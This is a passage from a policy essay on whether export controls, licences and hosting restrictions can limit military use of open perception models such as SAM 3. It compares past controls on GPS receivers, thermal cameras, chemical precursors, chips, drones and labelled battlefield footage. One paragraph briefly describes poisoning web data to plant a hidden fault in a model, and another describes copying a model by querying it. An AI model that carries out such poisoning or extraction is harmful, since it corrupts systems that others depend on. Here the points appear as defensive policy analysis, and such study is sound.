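An airliner flies at about 250 metres per second, so a limit of 600 separates airliners from ballistic missiles with a wide margin on either side. The limit has also stayed useful, because the speed a ballistic missile needs depends on gravity and doesn't change with the market.

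The same limit does not constrain slower weapons. Most cruise missiles fly at less than 900 kilometres per hour (about 250 metres per second), and propeller drones are slower still. For these, the rules rely on other features, covering receivers specially designed for military use or for large drones, receivers that decrypt the secure military signals, and certain antennas that resist jamming. Ordinary commercial receivers have none of these features, and Kim places them in a category that mostly needs no licence.

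Manufacturers helped the government draw this boundary in 1991, according to the RAND study. The new rules treated military receivers as munitions and let companies export civilian ones without restriction, which helped American firms expand abroad. Japan was already the second-largest producer, and a broader rule would probably have given Japanese companies more of the market.

The United States also tried to control the GPS signal itself. Under a policy called selective availability, the military added random errors to the public signal so that enemies could not use it for precise attacks. Civilian users found ways to correct the errors, and the Department of Transportation began building a system to cancel them for aircraft, so that, as Weeden points out, one federal agency was undoing the work of another. RAND recommended keeping the errors as a military option for the time being but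 warned that correction techniques were weakening the case for them. The government switched the errors off in May 2000, nearly six years before its own deadline.

RAND also thought a true rival to GPS was unlikely if the United States ran the system reliably and for free. According to Weeden, many American officials in the 1990s expected the same and hoped it would give Washington some control over navigation worldwide. Russia, the EU, China, Japan and India now run global or regional systems, and many phones use signals from several at once. Weeden concludes that policymakers should be realistic about what they can control and avoid assumptions about the pace of technological change.

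The evidence on the controls' military effect is mixed. In 2010 an American court convicted Chi Tong Kuok, a resident of Macau, of conspiring to export military encryption technology to China, including GPS equipment used by NATO forces. A buyer who risks prosecution presumably can't get an equivalent legally, so the controls on military receivers seem to have had some value. But the 2012 government report described in Inside GNSS also suggested that China was selling satellite-guided rockets and short-range ballistic missiles to customers in the Middle East and Africa.

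The receiver controls therefore probably raised the cost of accurate ballistic missiles and may have delayed them in some countries. They did not prevent satellite guidance from spreading, and they were never meant to keep ordinary receivers out of small drones. Armed forces now rely heavily on jamming instead, which can also disrupt civilian flights. Weeden cites a 2024 estimate by an aviation group that interference affected more than 1,500 flights a day.

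### Thermal cameras and the 9-hertz line

A thermal camera makes pictures from heat, so it works in the dark and shows a warm engine against cold ground. Firefighters and building inspectors use thermal cameras, and so do designers of gunsights and missile seekers. Export controls have focused partly on frame rate, the number of pictures a camera takes each second. Under American rules summarised by the U.S. Department of Energy, companies could sell a camera to almost any country without a licence if it took nine or fewer pictures a second, but faster cameras were in a stricter category. Many manufacturers sold the same model in a slower and a faster version.

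A moving vehicle illustrates the reason for the line. A truck travelling at 20 metres per second moves about 2.2 metres between pictures at 9 hertz, but only 0.33 metres at 60 hertz. A gunner or missile following the truck needs the faster camera, but a surveyor checking a wall for heat loss can use the slower one because the wall does not move.

Frame rate can depend on software, so in May 2009 BIS added a licence requirement for software that could raise an exported camera's frame rate above 9 hertz, according to the Federal Register (2009). The same rule removed most list-based licence requirements for certain mid-range cameras going to 36 countries, because foreign companies could increasingly supply them. Exporters still had to report those sales twice a year and get a licence for any known military user outside Canada.

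Three years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Critical Technology Assessment* (2012) tried to measure the effect on American industry with a survey of 45 companies. The estimated American share of world exports fell from 18.6% in 2002 to 8.2% in 2010, while China and South Korea gained the most. The companies named 106 foreign competitors in 23 countries. Of these competitors, 24 were in Belarus, China, India, Israel, Singapore and Taiwan, which were outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Some companies said the stricter munitions rules on heat detectors, the cameras' core chips, discouraged foreign customers.

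These figures don't prove that the controls caused the decline. The market shares came from trade codes that included more than night-vision products, and American exports rose in value for most of the period, but foreign exports grew faster. BIS listed recession, competition and unpredictable military orders as other likely causes of the market's volatility. The best evidence that licensing mattered is that American exports of one group of cameras rose 68% in 2010, the year after the rules on some of them eased, but the timing alone doesn't show that the easing caused the rise.

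The assessment also found that the number of pixels in an uncooled detector, the cheaper kind that works at room temperature, did not indicate a military application. In the lowest size range, manufacturers offered 232 dual-use camera models and 27 sold only to military customers. The two groups differed in features of the finished product, such as weapon mounts, stability software and rugged packaging.

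In 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls on sales to military buyers to a wider range of cameras. Its *Revision of License Requirements of Certain Cameras, Systems, or Related Components* (2024) reversed part of that decision. Over about a decade, officials had approved thousands of applications to sell to close allies' armed forces and refused none. The sales that needed a licence included cameras for checking visitors for fever at the entrance to a military building. BIS also acknowledged that its own controls, together with growing foreign production, had restricted American exports.

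Production had shifted towards China by then. In 2016 an American company, FLIR, and a French one, ULIS, accounted for more than 75% of the market by volume, according to Vision Systems Design's *Uncooled infrared imaging camera market trending upward*. Chinese manufacturers reached 50% of world shipments in 2023, according to Yole Group's *From challenger to leader*, and 60% in 2024. Yole Group's *Thermal Imaging and Sensing 2025* (2025) attributes most of the recent growth to industrial demand inside China, so Chinese companies would probably have expanded without help from American licensing. Western makers have concentrated on defence and other markets where customers ban or avoid Chinese cameras.

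The controls probably made good thermal cameras harder to get in the early 2000s, but they did not stop ordinary ones from spreading. They also cost American companies some sales, though nobody has separated that loss from the effects of Chinese competition. Cooled detectors, which are more sensitive and need refrigeration, may be easier to control. The 2012 survey found 10 foreign competitors making them and 60 making uncooled cameras.

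The 9-hertz threshold may also matter less now that software can search images. A detector looking for parked trucks works almost as well with nine images a second as with sixty. The threshold still limits tracking, which is the use it is best suited to restricting.

### Chemical precursors and the ban by purpose

Thiodiglycol is used to make ballpoint-pen ink, textile dyes and mustard gas. In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Western companies had supplied many of the ingredients. Several governments began to require licences for such ingredients, but their lists differed. The Australia Group first met in 1985 to make the lists match.

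The group now has more than 40 members. They share a list of precursors, tell one another about refused exports, and consult before approving a sale that another member has turned down. This matters because most precursors can be made in several countries, and a refusal achieves little if the buyer can order from another supplier.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It defines them to include all toxic chemicals and their precursors "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty, provided the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Under it, thiodiglycol is legal in an ink factory but is a chemical weapon in a mustard gas programme.

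The ban doesn't depend on a list, so it also covers new or ordinary substances when they are used as weapons. Chlorine disinfects drinking water and is not on the treaty's lists of monitored chemicals, but dropping it on a village violates the treaty. No list included Novichok nerve agents when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but the treaty still prohibited the attack. Its members added Novichoks to the lists the following year.

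Inspectors still use lists to decide where to look. The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules by their danger and civilian uses. A plant that makes, processes or uses more than a tonne of thiodiglycol a year must declare it, and larger plants are open to routine inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). If an ink company declares 50 tonnes but sells only enough ink to account for 5, an inspector can see that something is wrong without guessing the owner's intentions.

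The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. No other case here has a comparable record. But the destruction resulted from the treaty and governments' willingness to disarm, and it can't be credited to export licensing alone.

There is some evidence about licensing chemical weapons precursors. As suppliers became more cautious in the 1980s, Iraq built its own precursor plants. This cost it money and time but did not end its programme. A Dutch court later convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq large quantities of the precursor thiodiglycol. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, bought its ingredients largely inside Japan, where export controls didn't apply.

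Syria is the clearest failure. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus, and foreign ships removed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. International investigators later concluded that government forces had used both chlorine and sarin after joining. The treaty helped them establish this, but Russia's veto in the UN Security Council blocked much of the response. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

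Governments disagree about whether the Australia Group's export controls are compatible with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iran and other developing countries argue that the group discriminates against treaty members, who were promised open trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. The group's members reply that licensing helps them meet their duty under the treaty not to assist anyone's chemical weapons programme. Scholars differ on why so few armies use these weapons. The political scientist Richard Price credits a taboo that developed over the twentieth century, while others stress that gas is of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits. If the second explanation is right, controls on precursors succeeded partly because most armies didn't much want chemical weapons.

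For most countries, the combined system probably achieved prevention. For a determined government it raised costs, and against Aum Shinrikyo and Syria it failed.

### Five conditions, and how a published model scores

The cases suggest five conditions that make a component easier to control: few suppliers, a physical bottleneck, a measurable threshold that stays meaningful, a shared norm against the feared use, and misuse that outsiders can detect. In the table, 2 means a condition largely holds, 1 means it partly holds, and 0 means it mostly does not.

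| Condition | Fast computers | Navigation receivers | Thermal cameras | Chemical precursors | Published open-vocabulary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Physical bottleneck | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Threshold that stays meaningful | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Shared norm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Visible misuse | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total out of 10 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 1 |

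The totals roughly match how well each control worked, but they are not an independent test, because the conditions come from the same cases. Adding the scores also assumes that the conditions matter equally, which is unlikely. Someone could reasonably change several scores by a point, but it would take much larger changes to bring the published model's total close to that of chemical precursors.

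**Few suppliers.** American computer makers had few foreign competitors in 1998, which is the best reason to think that the controls on computers worked for a time. Two companies held a large share of the thermal camera market in 2016, but that didn't last. Developers in both the United States and China have already published open-vocabulary detectors, so these models score 0 on this criterion.

**A physical bottleneck.** Making chemical weapons takes tonnes of material and a plant to process it, and a thermal camera needs a detector that few factories can make. In the 2012 survey, 86% of the American companies that made uncooled cameras bought their detectors from other suppliers. A perception model scores 0 here because copying it costs almost nothing. Running it takes a camera and a computer, which are physical goods that governments could try to control separately.

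The 600-metre-per-second limit for satellite-navigation receivers has lasted because missiles need receivers that work above that speed and airliners don't. Export limits on computers were set in MTOPS, which measured only how fast a machine was. Accuracy scores for perception models resemble MTOPS, since a model that is better at finding bicycles is usually better at finding tanks too. They are also less stable, because they change with the wording of the prompt. A limit set above today's civilian models would need raising every year or so, as the computer limits did.

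A test of a specifically military ability would be closer to the receiver rule, but no physical law prevents a general model from passing it later. The score for published models is 0.

**A shared norm.** Most governments agreed that chemical weapons were unacceptable before they agreed to factory inspections. Few people, if any, think finding a truck in a photograph is wrong, and no general rule prohibits using software to find military targets. The closest thing to an emerging norm is the Geneva plan for an instrument on autonomous weapons. A score of 1 is generous, because the plan concerns complete weapons and may never be binding.

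**Visible misuse.** Chemical attacks cause recognisable symptoms and leave residues that laboratories can identify. A captured missile may contain a receiver marked with its maker's name. Perception software is much harder to trace, as the captured V2U drones showed, and a model used only to label training pictures is never installed in the weapon. The score is 0.

A private model that a company has fine-tuned for a munition scores higher, with a total of 3. It gains one point because fewer firms have suitable battlefield pictures, and another because the company holds the only copies until it delivers them. That is still lower than the score for thermal cameras, but the control lists probably cover such a model already. Encryption software, once it was public, would score about as low as a published detector, and the United States largely stopped trying to restrict it.

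The general purpose criterion is the most appealing part of the Chemical Weapons Convention to copy, since it restricts purposes rather than substances. A treaty could similarly ban weapons that strike people on a match to a text prompt, without restricting any model. Such a ban would be hard to verify. Inspectors can compare the chemicals an ink factory buys with the ink it sells, but a model has no equivalent quantity to check, because an army needs only one copy, as does a company that inspects roofs. Inspectors would have to examine the weapons and their makers' test records, and few armed forces have ever allowed outsiders to do that.

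## Would chips, training data or drones be easier to control?

A perception model needs a computer to run on and a vehicle to carry the camera before it can guide anything. For harder military tasks, it also needs pictures of what it must recognise. Chips and drones are physical goods, and armies usually guard their battlefield footage, so a government might control any of the three more easily than a file on a public website. The war in Ukraine provides evidence on all three.

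### The computer on board

Jamming can cut a drone's link to a distant data centre, so a drone that recognises things by itself has to do the calculations on board. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in April 2026, tight limits on size, weight and power rule out the most advanced chips. Graphics processors are still the best hardware because they do many calculations at once, and a delay of milliseconds can matter in an attack. Nvidia's Jetson modules combine a small graphics processor with memory on a board that fits in a drone or a warehouse robot.

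The American controls on AI chips are aimed at data centres. When BIS revised them in October 2023, it rated chips by "total processing performance", the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold was 4,800. Nvidia advertises 275 trillion 8-bit operations a second for its largest Orin module, the Jetson generation found in Russian drones:

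275 × 8 = 2,200

Even that figure is too high, because it relies on a shortcut that BIS leaves out of its calculation. Meta timed SAM 3 on an H200, a data-centre chip that scores about 15,800. Exporters can therefore send Orin modules to most countries without a licence, as they can most commercial electronics.

Russia is an exception. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to send it anything on the Commerce Control List, including low-sensitivity items, and normally refuses. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan also share a "common high priority list" of 50 customs codes covering the goods Russia most needs for its weapons. Integrated circuits, including processors and memory chips, make up the top tier because Russia can't make good substitutes and few companies anywhere can.

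### American parts in Russian drones

Ukraine's military intelligence keeps a public database of foreign parts recovered from Russian weapons. In January 2026 it listed more than 5,350 components. CSIS picked out the 705 that came from drones and could support AI.

| Type of part | Number recovered | Made by US-based companies | Other notable suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | just under 57% | Switzerland, over a fifth; the Netherlands, about 8% |
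| Memory | 122 | about 69% | |
| Sensors | 118 | about 38% | China, about 16%; Japan, just over 15% |

When the parts are weighted by these numbers, American companies made about 56% of them. Chinese companies made less than 9%, which is surprising because reporters often describe China as Russia's main supplier. But CSIS counted parts by where the company has its headquarters, so the shares don't necessarily reflect where the parts were made or who sold them to Russia. CSIS also left out motors, batteries and frames. The processor figure includes every chip that could in theory run a neural network, so most of the 465 are probably much simpler than a Jetson.

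The Jetson boards recovered from drones are better evidence. Examiners found Orin developer kits in a Shahed-136 attack drone and in the V2U, which CSIS now thinks probably operated without human control. They also found an older Jetson TX2 in a ZALA reconnaissance drone. The TX2 had been on sale for years before the invasion, so it could have come from old stock. Nvidia started selling Orin boards in March 2022, after the main restrictions began, so the controls failed to stop at least those.

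A database of wreckage can't show how many boards Russia wanted and didn't get, what it paid, or how long it waited. Those figures would settle whether the controls slowed production. CSIS offers a little indirect evidence from Kronshtadt, once a flagship Russian drone maker, which relied on foreign components and appeared to be heading for bankruptcy by August 2025. Examiners found plenty of American commercial parts in its Orion drone, but not the kind of computer that onboard AI needs. Sanctions were only one of the company's problems, along with debts, lawsuits and the loss of an investor.

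Export controls on large data-centre chips may have helped keep Russia from training its own models. Russia's official AI strategy acknowledges limited access to advanced computing, and CSIS finds that the country mostly adapts models developed elsewhere, such as the American Llama and the Chinese Qwen. If the controls contributed to that choice, they also made published models more useful to Russia.

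Detectors also need less and less computing power. Mirage already runs on a phone, and no government is likely to require licences for phones. Controls on onboard chips would have more effect on the larger general-purpose systems that most drones can't yet run.

### Half a million hours of footage

Armed forces and companies have begun to treat battlefield video as a product. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, announced a collection of more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine, labelled and ready for training. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) reports that the labels cover aerial objects, types of vehicle and activity on the ground. Peter Kant, the company's chief executive, didn't say where the company got the footage, but said it was valuable only because somebody had made it usable.

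The collection is open to "approved users" in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. Kant expects both civilian and military customers, with delivery drones and remote sensing as likely uses.

Ukraine shares its own footage under stricter conditions. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, describes a portal opened that March to allied governments and defence companies, with more than two million hours of video and five terabytes added daily. Much less of the footage is labelled. Avengers Labs, the platform run by the Ukrainian team that trained its early models on roadside cameras, holds about 5 million labelled frames, which would make only about 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second. Other armies can't easily copy the labels.

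A company must sign a licensing agreement to use Avengers Labs. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, officials check that the company's owners and managers have no ties to Russia and that it isn't under sanctions or operating in occupied territory. Brave1 Dataroom, a second platform built on software from the American company Palantir, has visual and thermal images of aerial targets and also requires a security check.

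Approved companies send their training code to the platform rather than receiving the footage, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that British firms, the first from abroad to gain access to Avengers Labs, work under the same limit. The ministry removes identifying details and delays the release of new material to protect soldiers. Like a catch-all control, these conditions depend on who the customer is, but Ukraine vets customers before granting access and can later revoke that access.

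A developer presumably leaves with a trained model, which can then be copied like any other file.

### Does labelled footage need an export licence?

Ukraine's licensing agreements are contracts about access and do not settle whether an export licence is needed. No control list has an entry specifically for labelled pictures of tanks. The closest are the Wassenaar entries for technical libraries (ML17.f) and required technology (ML22), and the American rules on technical data, all of which require a link to listed military items.

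A set of pictures labelled for one missile's seeker would therefore probably need a licence. Enabled Intelligence's collection is harder to classify, because the same labels could help a delivery drone avoid trucks. The company restricts access to approved users, which suggests it expects rules to apply, though it might also be doing so to reassure its military customers. Because of the restriction, the publication exemption doesn't apply to the footage.

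Russia can collect its own training data without anyone else's permission. Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) reports a defence ministry announcement that drone developers can now use a repository of processed combat video, and that more than 40 organisations have joined. Sputnik is Russian state media and the ministry had reasons to exaggerate, but the claim is plausible because an army that flies thousands of camera drones a day collects footage even when that isn't its aim.

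### Keeping commercial models and military systems apart

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), of the AI Now Institute and the messaging service Signal, argue in *Mind the Gap* that controls should target data. They point out that the chips and software in an AI system have familiar counterparts elsewhere, many of which existing rules already cover. In their view, AI systems differ in what they have learned, and limits on computing power miss small models built for one military task. They add that keeping a model's parameters secret doesn't help much, because an attacker can recover training data or build an imitation by sending the model enough queries.

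Khlaaf and colleagues are most concerned about personal data. Commercial models learn from photographs, posts and records that companies scraped from the web or bought from data brokers, and the same information can help an armed force find people. The researchers cite Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that relied on personal information and contributed to heavy civilian casualties in Gaza. They acknowledge that none of these is a commercial general-purpose model, but they treat the systems as a precedent for what such a model might make widely available.

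They therefore recommend that governments address personal data in training sets and extend limits on selling such data to models trained on it. They also recommend that armed forces be able to trace the data and labour behind any AI they use, and assess whether they can build models without commercial sources. The last recommendation is partly about security, because anyone who can alter web pages that a company later uses for training might plant a hidden fault in a model, and an army that builds on that model would inherit it.

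The argument about personal data is persuasive for systems that pick out individuals. A program that ranks a city's residents as possible targets needs data on who they are, whom they call and where they sleep, so cutting off that data would hamper it. But a detector that finds trucks needs none of it. If developers removed every name and identifiable face from SAM 3's training pictures, the model would still recognise trucks. It would probably still find people too, since they are recognisable from above without their faces.

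Copying a model by querying it also seems a smaller problem than Khlaaf and colleagues suggest. An outsider can send thousands of pictures to a hosted model but has few chances to query a private tank detector inside a munition. Nobody needs to copy a published detector this way, because anyone can download the original.

The security argument against military use of commercial models is sound, but an army that stops using them mostly protects itself. It gets a system it can check more thoroughly, while its enemies can still download the commercial models.

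Russia appears to be going in the opposite direction. ZALA Aero sells IRRA, software that checks live drone video for damaged pipelines, fires and floods. A soldier who operates the company's Lancet attack drone described an AI feature called "Ira" that takes over for the final approach. CSIS infers that the military and civilian drones share the same software. A similar name in one interview is weak evidence, but the inference fits CSIS's broader finding that Russian companies with both civilian and military customers have integrated AI most successfully. These companies have more varied data and can test and retrain their models on civilian work.

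### Ten pictures or five million

An army that wants to recognise an armoured vehicle it has never faced might need thousands of labelled pictures to train a detector from scratch, but ten or so can help a good deal if it starts from SAM 3. One hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 frames, so a single reconnaissance flight could supply far more than ten pictures.

The army needs so little military data because the general model has already learned from millions of civilian pictures. This is a serious problem for any plan to keep the model and military data apart. A government could stop Meta from training on battlefield footage and stop the footage's owners from sharing it with Meta, but the army would combine the model and the footage itself after the download. Separation would have to start before a general model is published, so it is too late for today's detectors.

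A large labelled dataset is still useful, because ten pictures of a howitzer in summer show little of how it looks under snow, in thermal video or half hidden by a net. In the disaster-image tests, the published models still did much worse than purpose-built ones on the harder tasks after a little fine-tuning. Ukraine's ministry says that private companies could hardly build a dataset like its own, and that the system trained on it detects 70% of enemy targets in real time. The ministry gives no rate of false alarms, so that figure can't be compared with the published tests.

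Battlefield data also goes out of date as armies change their camouflage and bring in new vehicles. A company that loses access to Avengers Labs keeps the models it has already trained, but they should gradually become less accurate. Ukraine therefore keeps some influence over its partners, which the publisher of an open-weight model doesn't have over its users.

Controls on labelled footage could therefore make difficult kinds of recognition slower and more expensive to achieve, but they would barely affect the ability to recognise trucks on an open road. Models such as SAM 3 are also making labels cheaper, which will probably reduce the advantage of having large collections of labelled footage within a few years, first for ordinary cameras and later for thermal ones.

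### The American drone rules of 2026

Until January 2026 the United States controlled exports of most commercial drones for national-security reasons. The rule covered drones that could fly out of the operator's sight for at least an hour, and those that could do so for 30 minutes to an hour if they could also cope with gusts of 46 kilometres an hour. Exporters needed a licence for almost everywhere except Australia, Canada and Britain.

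In January BIS let companies export drones with less than an hour's endurance to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement without a licence, because foreign manufacturers already sold many such drones. It also made it easier to sell long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones to close allies. BIS expected the changes to cut licence applications by 30 a year.

The August rule went much further. It dropped the wind test and raised the endurance threshold from 30 minutes to three hours (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026). Companies can export drones below the new threshold to most countries without a licence. BIS concluded that the old controls burdened American companies without being effective, because universities openly teach the knowledge needed to build a drone that flies for an hour or more, and open-source communities share it (DLA Piper, *Two US drone actions reshape export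 controls and import tariffs*, 2026). The United States raised its limits on exported computers in the 1990s for much the same reason.

BIS kept four kinds of control on the shorter-flying drones:

- Licences are still required for Russia, Belarus, Iran and a few other destinations.
- The drones and their software are now on the supplement to the military end-use rule, so an exporter needs a licence to sell them to a military customer in China and several other countries.
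- Drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres remain under missile controls.
- Drones that carry certain thermal cameras, lasers or gyroscopes remain under the stricter rules.

BIS worried that buyers could otherwise acquire the sensitive equipment by purchasing cheap drones with "easily-removable payloads", according to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*. BIS therefore treats the payload as the sensitive part of a small drone.

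The rule tightened controls on some products. WSGR points out that drones too limited to meet the old criteria used to be EAR99 or in another low-sensitivity category. Those that can fly out of the operator's sight are now listed, and a sale to China requires a check for military use. Some drone software is also newly listed. The new software entries might cover a detector modified to operate one of these drones, but almost certainly not a general model that a customer adds later.

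Adding perception software to the same supplement would have a similar effect, but drones were easier to list because BIS could describe them by flight time and range. Under the rule's guidance on military design, a manufacturer that adds even one feature for a military customer that civilian versions wouldn't have should check whether the drone counts as a military aircraft. An automatic mode for attacking vehicles would be such a feature, while a general object search sold to both farmers and soldiers might not.

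### China's controls on drones and parts

China has more power over the drone trade than the United States does. On the day of the August rule, President Trump announced tariffs of up to 100% on imported drones and components. He said in the proclamation that American manufacturers relied heavily on foreign motors, speed controllers and lithium-ion batteries. Because of that reliance, the United States can do little to restrict other countries' drones.

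China began controlling specified drone engines, cameras, radio equipment and anti-drone systems in September 2023, and placed a temporary control on some consumer drones. A year later it lifted the temporary control and extended the controls to more parts, including certain infrared equipment for identifying targets. It also banned the export of any unlisted civilian drone if the exporter knows, or should know, that the buyer will use it for military purposes.

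China and the United States have similar rules for ordinary drones. Neither requires a licence for most sales, and both try to catch military buyers. But the Chinese ban applies to military use in any country, whereas the American rule covers military customers in a short list of countries. China could in principle cut off a much larger share of the world's supply. Its enforcement probably depends on its relations with the buyer. In June 2026 it added American drone companies but no Russian ones to its list of foreign organisations.

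### Which control works against whom

Controls on chips work better against a state at war than controls on training data or drones. Russia collects its own footage and builds its own drones in large numbers, but most of the processors recovered from those drones came from American companies. An army that needs tens of thousands of boards has to keep buying them, and few companies make good ones. The boards found in wreckage show that Russia can still get them, but the controls probably raise its costs as long as weapons need more computing power than a phone provides. That advantage is already disappearing for simple detectors and may last a few years for larger models.

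| Actor | Onboard chips | Labelled military data | Drones and parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| State at war | Probably adds cost | Little effect: it films its own | Little effect if it builds its own |
| State without combat footage | Little effect unless it is under sanctions | Slows difficult recognition tasks | Some effect on long-range models and sensors |
| Armed group | Little effect: it needs few boards, or a phone | Strongest for difficult tasks | Strongest for long-range flight |
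| Individual | Almost none | Little effect | Mostly a matter for domestic law |

Labelled data is the better target for controls aimed at armed groups and at states without combat footage. There are few large collections, and their owners have military reasons to protect them and can check each user in advance. The control will last while the owners keep the footage on their own servers, but it will weaken as general models need fewer examples. A single leaked copy could end it sooner.

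Controls on complete drones work best against groups that want long range or sensitive cameras. The 300-kilometre limit for missile controls should stay useful longer than any limit on flight time, because the distance to a target doesn't shrink when consumer drones improve. The United States has largely given up on restricting drones that fly for less than three hours and now relies on sellers to notice military customers.

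None of these controls has much effect on one person with a hobby drone and a laptop. Someone who buys both in a local shop and downloads a model at home has exported nothing, so the relevant rules are domestic, such as those on registering drones and possessing explosives.

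## What can developers and hosting services prevent themselves?

Developers attach terms of use to their models, so someone who downloads a detector at home may break those terms without breaking any export law. The terms on a downloadable model have little practical force, because the developer cannot see what anyone does with a copy. Companies that host models can do much more because they can refuse customers, but a customer they turn away may be able to switch to a free model that is nearly as good.

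### The military clause in SAM 3's licence

Anyone who uses SAM 3 accepts Meta's *SAM License* (2025). Users confirm that they are not the target of sanctions or other trade controls. They also agree not to use the model, or let others use it, for activities subject to the ITAR (the American munitions rules) or for end uses that trade controls prohibit, "including those related to military or warfare purposes". The license also prohibits use for nuclear applications, espionage, and guns or illegal weapons.

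The word "those" is ambiguous. If it refers only to end uses that trade controls already prohibit, the clause adds little to the law, and an army under no trade restrictions could run SAM 3 on its reconnaissance pictures. If it refers to military uses in general, the same army would be in breach. Meta wrote a plainer ban for its language model Llama 3, which lists "military" and "warfare" among activities that risk death or injury and doesn't tie them to trade law. A court could infer from the different wording that Meta wanted a narrower ban for SAM 3.

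The SAM 3 licence's reference to the ITAR creates a different problem, because those rules don't distinguish harmful military work from protective work. An American contractor that used the model to clear unexploded shells for the Navy might breach the licence, even though the purpose is to save lives.

Licence terms vary between vision models. Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025), for a general image model that developers use as a base for detectors and other tools, has the same clause with only the model's name changed, so the clause looks like Meta's standard text for vision models rather than a response to what SAM 3 can find. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) released the detector in *Grounding DINO* under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that doesn't restrict what users do with the software, so an arms manufacturer could put the detector in a munition without breaching the licence.

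### Who could enforce the clause

Meta can end the SAM 3 licence of a user who breaches it, and the user must then delete the model. Any dispute goes to the courts of California. The licence gives no one else a role in enforcing it, so a government that found SAM 3 in an enemy's munition would have to persuade Meta to sue the enemy's army in California. Meta also states in the licence that it "does not process any information" about how people use the model, so it would learn of a breach only from someone else, such as an investigator examining a weapon's wreckage.

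Meta also may not own anything it can license. Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that copyright law mostly doesn't protect model weights. McCabe (2026) argues in *Shadow Derivatives* that the copyright rules on derivative works don't cover weights, because weights are functional and not expressive. This matters because copyright binds everyone who copies a work, while a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who received SAM 3 from a friend could argue that they never agreed to the license.

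Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended some accounts for violating terms that restrict how their models are used, but that none had sued for damages or an injunction. There appears to have been no lawsuit since then over military use of an open-weight model. Henderson and Lemley think courts should refuse to enforce many of these terms because they discourage honest research and limit competition, and that legislatures should decide which uses of AI to ban. They accept that this would leave developers with fewer ways to prevent harm. Their preference for statutes is reasonable in principle for military use, but export law barely covers published models, so for now neither statutes nor private terms do much to prevent it.

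A clause restricting military use was tested in public in November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes of the People's Liberation Army, had used Llama to build a military chatbot called ChatBIT. A Meta policy director said any use by that army was unauthorised, but the company had few ways to enforce its rules because the model was public, according to the Reuters report in Daily Maverick (2024). Meta played down the episode, saying that Chinese companies were releasing open models as fast as American companies or faster, Fortune (2024) reported. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the episode showed the need for export controls.

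Days later Meta made an exception to its ban for American agencies and their contractors. According to Deccan Herald, these included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. According to Fortune, the timing was probably a coincidence. Until then the ban had kept out American contractors, whose lawyers check licences, but not the Chinese researchers. The SAM 3 licence has no such exception, though Meta can agree to different terms with individual users in writing.

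Meta also reviews requests to download the official copy of SAM 3 from Hugging Face, a website that distributes models. One applicant, who wanted to pick out beds, sofas and fitness equipment in scans of rooms, complained of being rejected without a stated reason (urm15, in *Request for Manual Review of Rejected SAM 3 Access*). But the licence lets anyone who has the model pass it on with a copy of the terms, and third parties share a converted version, mlx-community's *sam3-5bit*, on the same site. Meta's review therefore has much less effect on whether someone can get the model than on whether they can get it from Meta.

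A developer could instead try to make the model bad at military work, for example by leaving armoured vehicles out of the training pictures. This would probably not last, because machine-made labels can restore what was left out, as they did for food in the SAM 3 team's experiment. The omission would also make the model worse for journalists who check war footage and people who clear minefields.

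### Services that can turn a customer away

Grounding DINO's developers took a different approach with a later detector, DINO-X. Customers need an access token from the host's website, according to SourcePulse's *DINO-X-API by IDEA-Research*. They send pictures and phrases to the host's servers, and cancelling a token ends the customer's access. But SAM 3 and DINO-X scored almost the same on everyday photographs, so a customer who lost access to DINO-X could switch to SAM 3 with little loss.

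Developers have more control over large general models, because the best ones are hosted and can't be downloaded. Anthropic's usage policy bans using its models to design or develop weapons. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service must also accept that policy, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*.

| Model | How users get it | Rule on military or weapons use | What the developer can do about a breach |
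|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | Download from Meta, or a copy from another user | Ban of uncertain scope | End the licence and sue, but not recall copies |
| DINOv3 | Download | Same clause as SAM 3 | Same |
| Grounding DINO | Download | None | Nothing, since there is no breach |
| Claude | Queries to a hosted service | Ban on weapons design and development | Block a request or close an account |

### What Anthropic measured

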